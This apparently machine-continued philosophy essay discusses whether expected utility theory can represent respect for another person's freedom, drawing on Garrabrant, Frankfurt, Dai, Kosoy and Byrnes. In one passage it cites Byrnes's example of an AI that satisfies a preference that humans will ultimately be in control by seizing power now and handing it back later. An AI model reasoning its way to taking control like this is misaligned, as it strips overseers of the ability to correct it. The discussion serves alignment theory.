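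Ann's outcomes cause less trouble. She can be certain of the outcome "Ben became a doctor, and his own choice settled it" if she is certain that he will choose medicine. A free choice can be perfectly predictable, since Ben can be free to choose music without being at all likely to. A fair toss must leave both results open, so the mother's preference for one is harder to fit into the VNM framework than respect for freedom is, even though the toss is the standard example.

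### Garrabrant's couple

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote the account of embedding, prefers to give up independence. In his example, a married couple make decisions together, and the wife wants to live in Atlanta while the husband wants to live in Boston. He feels more strongly about it, so they would move to Boston if those were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that he will get his dream job in California, which she likes about as much as Boston. They plan to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because the more likely outcome suits him so well.

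The couple therefore prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer an 80% chance of California with Atlanta as the fallback to the same chance with Boston as the fallback. This directly violates independence. Garrabrant doesn't think they are making a mistake.

He proposes a rule that allows such preferences. We work out each spouse's expected utility under a plan, take the geometric average of the two, and choose the plan with the highest average. When both spouses have equal weight, this is the same as choosing the plan with the highest product of their expected utilities. The utilities below are invented to fit his story.

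| City | Wife's utility | Husband's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, Boston is better, because the product of the couple's utilities is 6 for Boston and 3 for Atlanta. Now suppose there is an 80% chance of California, with Boston as the fallback. The wife's expected utility is 2 and the husband's is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6, so the product is 17.2. With Atlanta as the fallback, the wife's is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 and the husband's is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, so the product is about 18.0. Atlanta is now the better fallback, because it raises the wife's expected utility by 10% and lowers the husband's by less than 5%.

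Garrabrant considers whether someone could exploit the couple. Suppose the job falls through, and someone offers to let them move to Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny. They seem bound to accept, since they prefer Boston when those are the only options, but they would be paying for something they had just turned down for free. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they judge whole plans and keep to the one they made when California was still possible. If Ann judged plans this way, she could fund Ben's musical career without a trust to bind her, because a plan to fund whatever he picks is worth 12.4 to her, and a plan to fund him only if he picks medicine is worth 10.

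We could redescribe the couple's outcomes as we did the mother's, but the descriptions would have to include how likely California was, as in something like "living in Atlanta after an 80% chance of California". Distinguishing "living in Atlanta after missing out on California" from "living in Atlanta when California was never a possibility" is not enough, because the couple also care about the probability. With the utilities in the table, Atlanta is the better fallback if the chance of the job is more than 1/3, and Boston is better if it is less. The couple may include their own estimate of their chances, because it is a fact about the world, but few people would describe where they live in this way.

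Anna Salamon discusses this case in the comments on her post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*. She accepts that one could say the couple obey independence and also care about the fairness of the process, but she finds it more natural to say that they violate the axiom. The mathematics doesn't show that she is wrong, because the same behaviour fits either description. She prefers the one that uses words for cities and jobs in their ordinary sense.

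Her point has less force against Ann's utilities. "He became a doctor because he chose to" is an ordinary thing to say, and people drew this distinction long before there were axioms of expected utility. Ann's redescription needs no probabilities, and it uses only a fact she already cared about, which is how Ben came by his career.

### Having a utility function and using one

The reply refutes the claim that no VNM utility function can represent respect for another person's freedom. The table of four outcomes is a counterexample, if a history can record whether Ben's choice settled his career. But if outcomes can include anything, the axioms may no longer rule anything out. Steven Byrnes calls it "true but trivial" that an agent should have a utility function in that case.

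Even if they do, it doesn't follow that a utility function is the best way to express what Ann values. Habryka, who defends the axioms in the discussion of Salamon's post, makes a similar concession. He thinks an agent whom nobody can exploit behaves as if she had some utility function. But she may have no access to it, it may not divide the world in a natural way, and writing it down may not help anyone predict what she will do.

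Suppose that Ann's policy is simply to fund whatever Ben picks. If she rates medicine at 10 and music at 4, we can represent this policy by adding more than 6 to the value of whichever option he chooses. If Ben then starts to consider professional poker, which Ann rates at 1, we have to add more than 9, even though her policy hasn't changed.

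## Whether a physical history records freedom

Ann rates a medical career for Ben at 13 if he chose it himself and at 10 if something else settled it. A history can contain this difference only if something in the world makes it true that he chose for himself. That is true partly because he would have studied music if he had decided to, though he may never decide to. So the reply that procedures are part of the world works only if a complete account of what happens also fixes what would have happened.

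### The device that never acts

Harry Frankfurt's 1969 case challenges this premise. Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not reveal his intentions. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and will step in only if he sees that Jones is going to decide against it. Jones decides for his own reasons to do it, and Black never steps in, so Frankfurt held Jones responsible. Later versions replace Black with a device in Jones's brain.

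Suppose Ann has hidden such a device in Ben's head. If he starts to lean towards music, it will turn him towards medicine. He chooses medicine unprompted, and the device stays idle. In a second history there is no device, and Ben has the same thoughts, says the same words and enrols on the same course. If he is free only in the second history, his freedom seems to depend on something other than what happened.

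If self-direction requires only that Ben's deliberation produces the result, he has it in both histories, and there is no hidden fact about it to record. The puzzle concerns the other senses of freedom, since Ben has only one option and no security with the device in his head.

But the two histories do differ in some events. The device takes up space and draws power, and it has to monitor Ben's brain to detect when to act. The histories match only in the events we would mention in telling the story. A locked door is a harder case, because a bolt can keep it shut without anything happening to the bolt. Still, a complete physical description includes the bolt's position at every moment. Ann's two policies, paying for either course and paying only for medicine, also differ physically. If Ben is certain to choose medicine, she writes the same cheque under both, but her brain is in a different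 state, and a letter in the college's files may be different too.

We need the laws of nature to infer from the bolt that the option was missing. Using David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, we can roughly work out whether Ben's choice settled his career.

1. Take the state of the world just before Ben decides.
2. Change his decision from medicine to music, and change as little else as possible.
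3. Use the laws to work out what happens next.
4. See whether he becomes a musician.

The method uses only the actual history and the laws, so it gives the same answer whenever those are the same. Ann can therefore define her utility function on histories and still give weight to options that nobody took.

### Where the method is open to dispute

Lewis thought that the laws are just the best summary of everything that happens. On that view, two histories that match completely must have the same laws. Other philosophers think that laws are more than a summary. Michael Tooley imagined two kinds of particle that never meet. There might be a law about what they would do if they met, but nothing that ever happens would show what it was. If a device's operation depended on such a law, two matching histories could differ in whether Ben was free. Ann can handle this by including the laws in her outcomes,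 which no axiom forbids. In practice she doesn't need to, because bolts and cheques depend on laws whose effects appear throughout history.

The instruction to "change as little else as possible" causes more trouble. If Ben had been going to choose music, he would have had a different childhood, and Ann might have learned to love music alongside him. The usual approach rules out these differences by keeping the past as it was until shortly before the decision. But we have to choose what to keep fixed, and that choice can affect the answer, as it did when Ann enrolled Ben based on a prediction.

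There may also be no definite answer to whether Ann would have paid for music. If she hasn't thought about it and her choice would depend on a truly random process in her brain, perhaps the most we can say is that there was a 0.7 chance she would have paid. Ann could write this chance into the outcome and add 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 to its utility instead of 3. This is less awkward than writing a fair toss into an outcome, because Ben can be certain to choose medicine even if it was a matter of chance whether Ann would have paid for music.

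Some philosophers, such as Peter van Inwagen, would reject the method if the past and the laws of nature determine everything we do. They would say that Ben could not then have decided on music and so was not free, whatever would have happened if he had decided on it. But on their view, determinism would remove his freedom whether Ann paid for both courses or only for medicine. Anyone who thinks these policies treat him differently needs a test like the one above, even if it doesn't capture everything we mean by freedom.

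### Which procedure a brain carries out

Even if a history records Ben's options, it may not record anyone's decision procedure. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every procedure of a certain simple kind. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

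Consider a program that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock that warms up in the morning sun.

| Time | Temperature of the rock | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 10° | A |
| 10:00 | 11° | B |
| 11:00 | 12° | A |
| 12:00 | 13° | B |

We can say that the rock is in state A when its temperature is 10° or 12°, and in state B when it is 11° or 13°. The rock then goes through the same states as the program, in the same order. Since it is never at the same temperature twice, we could define the states to fit any other sequence. If this is enough to run a program, every history contains every procedure. Ann would then have no reason to prefer one history to another because of the procedures in it, and the reply would fail.

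David Chalmers answered in 1996 that a program specifies what would follow each state, including states that never come up. This program always goes from A to B, but if a cloud had covered the sun at eleven, the rock would have stayed at 12°, and so in state A. The rock therefore doesn't run the program, although it happened to go through the right states.

Ann's two policies show why this condition matters.

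| Ann's procedure | If Ben says "medicine" | If Ben says "music" |
|---|---|---|
| Fund whatever he picks | Pay | Pay |
| Fund only medicine | Pay | Refuse |

If Ben says "medicine", we can use Putnam's method to attribute either procedure to Ann. Under Chalmers's condition, which procedure she followed depends on what she would have done if Ben had said "music". Facts about procedures therefore depend on facts about options not taken, and the same method can supply both kinds of fact.

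Chalmers conceded that getting the counterfactuals right is not enough. A rock with a reliable clock and an adjustable dial could still count as running any program that takes no input. The clock keeps the rock's states from repeating even if something disturbs it, and the unused dial settings can stand for the states that the program never reaches. He therefore also required that a program's state have several parts, that each correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and that these physical parts affect one another as the program specifies. A computer running WordStar meets this condition, but a wall almost certainly does not.

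The stricter condition still allows a brain to run many programs at once. Ann's brain may run "fund whatever Ben picks" along with a far more detailed program that describes her neurons. If she values deciding in a certain way, she has to specify the level of description and how far the counterfactuals should extend. A rule to fund whatever Ben picks and a list that reads "medicine: pay; music: pay" agree on both careers, but only the rule covers a request to play poker.

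### Preferences over the running of programs

Two proposals from decision theory build procedures into preferences. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which became the basis of updateless decision theory, treats the physical universe as a program that contains the agent's decision algorithm as a subroutine. The algorithm, S, takes an input X, made up of all the agent's memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. Its choice of Y affects every program that runs S on X, as well as programs that contain a different subroutine that always gives the same outputs as S.

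The agent has a list of programs that it cares about, P₁, P₂ and so on. The execution history of a program is a record of how it runs, and the agent has a utility function U on lists of execution histories, ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩. Given the input X, it chooses the output Y that maximises

Σ p(E₁, E₂, … | Y) · U(E₁, E₂, …),

where p is the probability it gives to those execution histories on the supposition that S returns Y. The agent needs probabilities even though the programs are fixed, because it can't work out everything about how they will run. Dai offers expected utility only as a placeholder for a proper theory of mathematical uncertainty.

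An execution history includes intermediate steps as well as the final result, so U can distinguish a career that Ben chose by deliberating from the same career drawn from an urn. U is less able to account for options that nobody takes. Suppose Ann is S, and P₁ is a universe in which Ben says "medicine". P₁ never runs S on the input "music", so what Ann would have answered makes no difference to E₁. If she cares only about E₁, she must be indifferent between being willing to fund either course and being willing to fund only medicine.

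Her answer would matter if something else in P₁ calculated it, as happens in Dai's first example, counterfactual mugging. An agent starts with $100, and a predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the money on heads. If the predictions are always right, an agent who would pay ends up with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050. An agent who would refuse ends up with $100 either way. Even when the coin lands tails, the physical history contains a trace of what the agent would have done on heads, because Omega has to calculate it.

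Nobody predicts Ann, but she can add a second program, P₂, to her list, in which Ben says "music". Suppose she gives 10 points for a medical career in P₁, and 3 more if Ben becomes a musician in P₂. Funding either course is then worth 13, and funding only medicine is worth 10, even if she is sure that P₁ describes the actual world. If the weight of each program were just its probability of being the actual world, P₂ would have no weight and the 3 points would not count. But Dai's utility functions apply to the whole list, so an agent can care about programs for other reasons. Ann's list then serves the same purpose as asking what f(a, b) would be for every b.

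Dai also considers an agent with preferences over all mathematical structures. Such an agent could care directly about the mathematical fact that S returns "pay" on the input "music", whether or not any universe runs that calculation. Dai leaves open how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

### Which computations the universe runs

Dai's theory starts from programs and doesn't say how to find them in a physical world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (2021) try to fill this gap in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. They hold that value belongs to the computations that physical processes carry out, not to the processes themselves.

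- Γ is a set of computational universes, each of which gives a result for every program under consideration. One might say that Ann's procedure returns "pay" on the input "music", and another that it returns "refuse".
- Φ is a set of possible physical states. Different hypotheses can use different sets, so one may describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms of everyday objects.
- α is a set of computational universes that the physical world fails to tell apart. The world runs a computation if every member of α gives the same result for it.
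- L is a loss function, which works like a utility function except that lower numbers are better. It applies to pairs (y, α), where y is the true computational universe and belongs to α.

For example, if 7 × 9 is 63 according to some members of α and 42 according to others, nothing in the physical world depends on which is right. Nobody has worked out the answer in their head or on a working calculator, or arranged 63 objects in seven rows of nine.

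The bridge transform turns an agent's beliefs about Γ and Φ into beliefs about α. Roughly, it treats the world as running a program if the physical facts would have been different had the program given a different result. Suppose we don't know whether Ann's procedure returns "pay" or "refuse" on the input "music". The probability that her letter to the college contains a promise to fund any course is 0.9 if the procedure returns "pay" and 0.2 if it returns "refuse". Kosoy and Appel prove that, in a simple case like this, the probability that the world doesn't run the program is at most 1 minus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference the program's result makes to the probability of any event. Here, the probability that the world doesn't run Ann's procedure is at most 1 − (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.3.

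If the letter and everything else would be the same either way, the world need not run the program. L can still take Ann's answer into account, because y gives results even for programs that never run. But under the theory, an agent cannot be certain of a result that nothing in the world has computed.

The agent has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it treats none as more likely than another. It picks the policy with the lowest expected loss in the worst case. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy explains that infra-Bayesianism is meant for learners who can't assume that the true environment is among their hypotheses. An embedded agent is always in this position, because it is smaller than its world. Such an agent can violate the VNM independence axiom, so L is not a VNM utility function, but L still shows how an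 agent could rate computations.

Where a computation takes place makes no difference under the theory, which is a problem for self-direction. If Ann predicts Ben by simulating his deliberation in full and then enrols him without asking, his deliberation has still taken place and his career depends on the result. By the theory's measure, she has done as well as if she had let him choose. To object, she would have to point to some other computation that differs, such as Ben's reaction to finding himself enrolled. The problem is smaller if she uses a rule of thumb, because she can then predict roughly how his deliberation would turn out without running it.

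### Wanting a computation not to run

In the original theory, the bridge transform can establish that the world runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal some small feature that depends on the program. Suppose Ann plans for the worst case, and assigns a loss of 5 to a world in which someone runs a detailed simulation of Ben in pain and 0 to a world in which nobody does. She can never rule the simulation out, so her worst case is a loss of 5 whatever she does, and her dislike of the simulation can't affect her choices.

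Kosoy and Appel therefore consider only loss functions that never increase when the world runs more computations, a restriction they call the monotonicity principle. In discussion, Kosoy gives the example of an agent that cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent may prefer either experience to the other, but it can't prefer having neither to having one, or having only one to having both.

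It follows that the destruction of everything is the worst possible outcome, and that creating another world cut off from this one never makes things worse. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, no outcome is worse than its own death.

Under the restriction, Ann can want the world to run Ben's deliberation, but she can't want it not to run an AI's detailed plan of his whole life or her own scheming about how to steer him. A ban on a procedure is a wish that the world not run it, so the theory can treat some procedures as good but none as bad.

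*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* objects that the principle contradicts the common belief that it is bad to create people who will suffer. The post also argues that the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism itself under some reasonable extra assumptions, so the problem may come from planning for the worst case rather than from the focus on computations. Kosoy and Appel acknowledged the conflict with human preferences. They suggested, among other possibilities, that humans are not perfect physicalists, that something is wrong with the formalism, or that we should accept the consequences. About a year later, Kosoy still considered this conflict the strongest objection to the theory.

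*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which credits Kosoy with the mathematics, revises the theory to remove the restriction. Its "conservative" bridge transform keeps only the possibilities in which the world runs as few computations as the agent's beliefs allow. An agent can then believe, and prefer, that nobody is running a given program. Ann's loss of 5 for the simulation now affects her choices, and she can still use rough knowledge of Ben to work out what would hurt him.

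The revision has a flaw that the original transform lacks. Suppose there are two computational universes and only one possible physical state. An agent who has no idea which computational universe is correct will conclude that the physical world doesn't depend on the computation. If she then learns that the first is correct, she will conclude that the world does run the computation. Learning more should only rule out possibilities, but here it reintroduces one she had dismissed. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also identifies the lack of a theory of learning as the biggest remaining gap. An agent that is too afraid of running harmful computations may struggle to learn, and the post suggests that it might have to tolerate a little of this risk.

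### When the payoff depends on the algorithm

Ann may care about her own procedure as well as Ben's. Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on decision theory helps explain why this is a special case. He calls a problem action-determined if the only thing about the agent that affects the payoffs is what she has already done. He calls it decision-determined if the only thing about her that affects them is what she decides, or would decide, in the choices she faces at some point in the problem. In other problems, the payoffs may depend on the algorithm that produces her decision.

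In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes and can take both or only the second. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, agents who take only the second box average 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Agents who take both average $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $101,000. How they reached their decisions makes no difference, so the problem is decision-determined. But in the version Robert Nozick published in 1969, the predictor also leaves the second box empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. Someone who reasons her way to taking only the second box then does better than someone who does so because of a coin toss.

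We may not be able to tell from a record of past choices and payoffs which kind of problem someone faces. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines, A and B. People with a certain gene would be ill for only a day if they took B, but none of them has ever tried it. Everyone who has taken A was ill for a week, and everyone who has taken B was ill for a month, so it looks as if the length of the illness depends only on the choice of vaccine. To know what the payoffs depend on, we need to know the mechanism that produces them, just as we needed the laws of nature to find out what Ben's options were.

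Suppose Ann adds 2 to the utility of any history in which she reaches her decision without starting from the career she wants for Ben. Her payoff then depends on the algorithm she uses to decide, even if no predictor is involved. Anna Salamon's *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* explains in a footnote why standard decision theories leave this out. Causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they cause, fits an agent whose thoughts affect the world only through her acts. Updateless decision theory also lets her algorithm affect the world directly, for instance through a brain scan, but assumes that the details of how she runs it don't matter.

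The VNM axioms make neither assumption, so a utility function on full histories can include Ann's 2 points. But she would lose those points if she used the function to decide, even if she then left the choice to Ben. To compare her options, she would multiply the 10 points for medicine and the 4 for music by their probabilities, so she would be starting from the career she wants for him.

She can still pursue this value indirectly. She might calculate once that it would be better to become someone who doesn't think about Ben's career in this way, and then work on her habits. That first decision would not earn the 2 points, but later ones could. A trust would not help, because it would restrict what she pays for but not how she reasons about it.

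Ann may reason well even if she never manages to change her habits. Yudkowsky argues that agents with higher payoffs haven't necessarily made better decisions when a problem favours them for other reasons. For almost any way of deciding, we can invent a problem that rewards it. Someone who had never wanted anything in particular for Ben would collect Ann's 2 points without trying.

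## Whether richer outcomes make the theory empty

Ann can give points for Ben's career, for his having chosen it, and for the way she herself reasons about it. The axioms also allow her to give points for signing the cheque in green ink or for refusing to pay on Tuesdays. Critics object that if outcomes may include anything, some utility function will fit whatever a person does, so we learn nothing about her by calling her an expected utility maximiser. If they are right, the reply that procedures are part of the world makes the theory empty.

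### A utility function for any behaviour

The charge rests on a simple construction. Let a history be a sequence of the things Ann observes and the things she does. Let π be her actual pattern of behaviour, which gives what she would do in every situation she might reach. Now define

u(h) = 1 if Ann acts according to π at every point in the history h, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

If Ann follows π, her history is certain to have utility 1, so her expected utility is 1. If she departs from π in a situation she has a chance r of reaching, her expected utility is at most 1 − r. So whatever she does, she maximises the expected value of this function. If she sometimes tosses a coin to decide, we can count tossing the coin and obeying it as part of π.

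The construction works whether Ann lets Ben choose, imposes medicine, or alternates between the two by the day of the week. A commenter on *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* gives the example of a robot that only twitches, which also maximises some utility function. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes credits the general point to Rohin Shah, who observed in 2018 that an agent with preferences over whole histories can behave in any way without violating them.

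This does not mean that the axioms allow any preferences. If Ann told us that she prefers history A to B, B to C, and C to A, no utility function could represent what she told us. The trouble is that her behaviour can't reveal such a cycle. Thoma explains why with three outcomes that an agent seems to rank in a circle, a ≺ b ≺ c ≺ a, where ≺ means "is worse than". If we call the first a "a when the alternative is b" and the last one "a when the alternative is c", we get

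a₁ ≺ b ≺ c ≺ a₂,

which is an ordinary ranking. And if outcomes are detailed enough, none of them ever occurs twice, so we can't catch anyone going back to where she started.

The 1-and-0 function fits Ann's respectful conduct, but a similar function would fit disrespectful conduct just as well. The four outcomes we used earlier, with utilities of 13, 10, 7 and 4, are more informative because they rule out some behaviour. Suppose Ann leaves the choice to Ben when she thinks the chance that he will choose medicine is 20% or 90%, but imposes medicine when she thinks it is 50%. Whatever utilities we give the four outcomes, the value of leaving the choice to him changes along a straight line as the probability rises, while the value of imposing medicine stays the same. A straight line above a fixed level at 20% and 90% is also above it at 50%. So no utility function on those four outcomes fits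 this behaviour, although the 1-and-0 function does.

### The diner and the waiter

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example of a money pump in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. A diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She starts with a slice of mushroom, pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom for free. She ends up with the slice she started with and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because she would have done strictly better by keeping her first slice.

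In a note, Yudkowsky admits that the argument assumes the diner would rather have more money than less. Byrnes points out that it also assumes she cares which pizza she ends up with. Perhaps she has no preference about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. In that case she has spent a little money on something she enjoys and hasn't harmed herself.

Byrnes uses "preferences about future states" to mean preferences about how the world is after a course of action has finished, and ideally long after. The diner's pleasure comes from the waiter's running, which is still in the future when she orders but happens during the course of action.

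We can still test Byrnes's explanation. If the diner values each of the waiter's trips at two pence, she should pay a penny to swap a mushroom slice for an identical one. She should also stop paying if the restaurant replaces the waiter with a conveyor belt. Someone with circular tastes in pizza would refuse to pay for the identical slice but would keep paying for swaps after the belt was installed. A defender could revise the explanation after every test, but we would have less and less reason to believe it.

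Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows what we lose if we accept every redescription. Robert runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $10,000 on hygiene training that saves an expected 100 people. If his choices don't fit any consistent price for a life, he could save more people by moving money around, apart from complications with very large purchases. The case comes from an experiment published in 2000. Most participants were angry with Robert for even considering spending the money on anything but the child, so they seem to have cared about how he reached his decision.

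If Robert's outcomes include "I never put a price on a life", he can skip the training without acting against his own preferences, even though just as many people die. To criticize him, we would have to argue that he should care more about the patients and less about how he decides, and the axioms don't help us with that.

### Three uses of "VNM"

The discussion of Anna Salamon's post is partly a dispute about how much of this the theorem covers. Byrnes thinks the theorem has interesting content only when outcomes are future states. His example is an AI that people want to keep under their control. "Humans will ultimately be in control" is a preference about a future state, so an AI could satisfy it by taking power now and handing it back later. "Humans will remain in control" is not, because it also concerns everything that happens in between.

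Ann could draw the same distinction. She might want Ben to be in charge of his career when he is fifty, which allows her to impose medicine now and step back later, or she might want him to stay in charge, which does not. On Byrnes's narrow reading, a VNM utility function can represent only the first preference, so the argument that respect for freedom has no place in a utility function succeeds.

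However, Byrnes doesn't think people's or AIs' preferences must all be about future states. He proposes an AI that scores each plan by how many paperclips it would produce and by how well it fits the idea that humans remain in control, and combines the two scores. This has the same form as Ann's utilities, which combine Ben's career with whether he chose it. The narrow reading isn't standard even in the research Byrnes discusses. He had thought that earlier attempts to design an AI that people could switch off used utility functions over future states. He corrected the essay after a commenter pointed out that the papers defined utility or reward on whole histories.

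Oliver Habryka takes a broader view. His test is roughly whether anyone can exploit the agent with a series of bets, and an agent can pass it while caring about how its own mind works.

Salamon uses "VNM agent" for something more specific, which has a fixed utility function and always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. She lists four assumptions that she thinks we make when we apply the theorem to real minds:

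- The agent gains or loses nothing by running its mind in one way instead of another.
- Its preferences satisfy independence.
- It cares only about the external world, not about its own process of deciding.
- It can reliably direct its actions at the external outcomes it wants.

Habryka replies that the axioms require only the second. Salamon answers that the axioms refer to an agent with preferences, which is hard to make sense of without a mind that persists while it thinks and acts. Another participant agrees that a persistent mind is necessary, but says that without one there would be nothing to call rational or irrational.

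The three uses give different verdicts on Ann.

| Use of "VNM" | Can she value Ben's way of deciding? | Can she value her own way of deciding? |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: preferences about future states | No | No |
| Salamon: a fixed utility function on the external world | Yes | No |
| Habryka: preferences that nobody can exploit | Yes | Yes |

Much of the dispute therefore disappears once we say which use we mean. One participant asks for this, and points out that we can call someone exploited only relative to some view of what counts as a consequence. Nobody has to accept a view that leaves out what she cares about. Habryka's own example supports this, since he says he wouldn't pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another one back "unless I really like driving in taxis". Byrnes explains the diner in the same way. So we can't use Habryka's test to judge whether someone is rational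 until we know what she wants.

The participants still disagree about how much reason the exploitation arguments give anyone to satisfy the axioms. Habryka thinks the arguments give a pretty good reason, Byrnes thinks they apply only to preferences about the distant future, and another participant thinks they don't give anyone reason to satisfy all four axioms.

Byrnes describes a hypothesis that if a mind thought for long enough, even a weak preference about the distant future would crowd out a strong preference for acting virtuously. He doubts it, because an agent who cares about something has a reason not to turn herself into someone who doesn't. This applies to Ann's respect for Ben as much as to her wish for a doctor in the family. Byrnes accepts that, other things being equal, an agent who cares only about the distant future will have more effect on it. By the same reasoning, Ann would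 produce more doctors if she cared only about producing them. Caring about Ben too would mean fewer doctors, but that doesn't show that her preferences are inconsistent.

### Rules for distinguishing outcomes

Several philosophers have tried to keep rich outcomes while limiting how finely we may divide them. John Broome, who defended redescribing the coin toss, proposed in 1991 that we treat two outcomes as different only if someone could rationally prefer one to the other. We can also leave the outcomes as they are and say that rationality requires indifference between certain pairs. If it requires indifference between a₁ and a₂ in Thoma's example, splitting a in two doesn't help, since a₂ is better than c, c is better than b, and b is better than a₁.

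Broome's rule blocks the 1-and-0 construction. That function divides histories by whether Ann does what she would have done anyway, and this alone seems to be no reason to prefer one history to another. So the rule would merge histories that differ in no other relevant way. What the rule implies about the diner is less clear, because enjoying a waiter's exertions is unkind but may not be irrational.

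Respect for freedom seems to pass this test easily, since few people would call it irrational to prefer that Ben became a doctor because he chose to, rather than because Ann left him no alternative. But a sceptic who thinks that choice matters only for its results might call that preference irrational. If the sceptic were right, we would have to treat the two outcomes as one, and Ann's utility function could no longer give any weight to Ben's freedom. The axioms would then rule out her preference only with the help of a judgment about what is worth caring about, which expected utility theory is normally supposed to avoid.

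Philip Pettit's rule relies on psychology instead. We distinguish two outcomes if and only if they differ in some quality that the agent cares about, and we must be able to identify what she cares about without looking at her preferences over outcomes. Ann can tell us that she cares about Ben's control over his life, and we can check this against how she talks and what upsets her. The diner who has never thought about the waiter can't cite him as a difference between two outcomes.

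James Dreier's rule is equivalent to Joyce's test, so any actual preference is enough to separate two outcomes. How much this excludes depends on what a preference is. If it is a judgment, the rule can still exclude some distinctions, because the diner may admit that she doesn't think a slice is any better for having been round the circle. If it is a tendency to choose, anything she does can count as evidence that she has a preference.

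As Thoma notes, the axioms are more restrictive when outcomes are coarser. Broome's and Pettit's rules can give coarser outcomes than Dreier's. Ann's four outcomes satisfy Dreier's and Pettit's rules, and they satisfy Broome's unless the sceptic is right. Of the restrictions considered so far, only the limit to future states clearly excludes what she values.

### What people don't care about

Fallenstein's answer to the emptiness charge needs no rule about what is rational. People may care about any feature of the world, but in fact they are indifferent to most of them, and the theory has something to say about how they treat those. (Fallenstein also wants to exclude preferences that depend on which agent is acting, but that is a separate restriction.)

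One of Fallenstein's examples is a bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet pays $1. There is a 3% chance that the host will be called away, cancel the game and send a book as consolation. By the independence axiom, anyone who would bet on heads if the game were certain to go ahead should still bet on heads. We could invent a utility function for someone who switches to tails because of the 3% chance. She might, for example, especially want to have bet on tails in a game that never took place. No axiom forbids this preference, but hardly anyone has it, so the theory still implies that nearly everyone should bet on heads.

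The same is true of Ann. She doesn't care about the colour of the ink or the day of the week, so we can't use them to excuse a pattern of choices that her four outcomes rule out. If she cares about another yes-or-no feature, such as whether Ben could have relied on the money even if they had quarrelled, she has eight outcomes, and with n such features she has 2ⁿ. Each new feature allows more choices that would otherwise look inconsistent. But the theory still applies to her as long as we include features because she cares about them, and not just to explain her latest choice.

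On this view, the theory gets its content from facts about the agent as well as from the axioms. A commenter on Fallenstein's essay, *Why you must maximize expected utility*, says that the theorem doesn't require anyone to act differently, since it shows only that some agent who maximises expected utility would make the same choices as you. That is true of someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms. But if the diner really cares only about pizza and money, she has no utility function, and she can't get one without giving up at least one of her three preferences.

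Simplicity also helps separate informative utility functions from empty ones. To write down the 1-and-0 function, we need a list of what Ann would do in every situation, so we can't learn anything from it that isn't already on the list. Her four numbers are much shorter than such a list, and we can use them to work out what she should do when her beliefs about Ben change.

### Lotteries that cannot happen

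A second problem with rich outcomes is that Ann has to rank some lotteries that may be impossible. This problem would remain even if we knew exactly what she cared about, though it is less serious for her outcomes than for the mother's fair toss.

Her best outcome, with a utility of 13, is that Ben becomes a doctor by his own choice. Her worst, with a utility of 4, is that he becomes a musician for some other reason. Imposing medicine has a utility of 10, which is (10 − 4)/(13 − 4) = 2/3 of the way from the worst to the best. So she has to be indifferent between imposing medicine and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of the best outcome and a 1/3 chance of the worst.

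This lottery is hard to specify. Ann can't put two balls marked "medicine, freely chosen by Ben" and one marked "music, imposed" in an urn and carry out whichever she draws, because if the draw determines that Ben will be a doctor, he hasn't freely chosen it. She could instead let Ben choose if she draws either of the first two balls, and impose music if she draws the third. But this gives the right odds only if she is certain that Ben would choose medicine. She may also mind that the draw could have taken the decision away from him, in which case the lottery doesn't lead to the outcomes we started with.

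If utility measures how strongly Ann wants something, the number 10 may still make sense, but we would need another way to find it. If utility only summarises her preferences, the number depends on how she ranks a gamble she may never be able to face.

Savage's theory has a worse version of the problem. He represents acts as functions that give an outcome for each state of the world, and his agent must rank every such function. According to *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* (2025), these include an act that brings about a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. The agent must also rank constant acts, which lead to the same outcome in every state. One of Ann's constant acts would make Ben a doctor by his own choice even in the state where he chooses music, which is a contradiction.

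The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* that impossible lotteries also weaken the case for satisfying the axioms. There is no good reason to think people have preferences about such lotteries. If Ann has none, she violates completeness, but nobody can exploit her, because nobody can offer her the missing choices. Money pumps also require the same outcome to appear at several points in a series of choices, which may be impossible if outcomes include how Ann chose.

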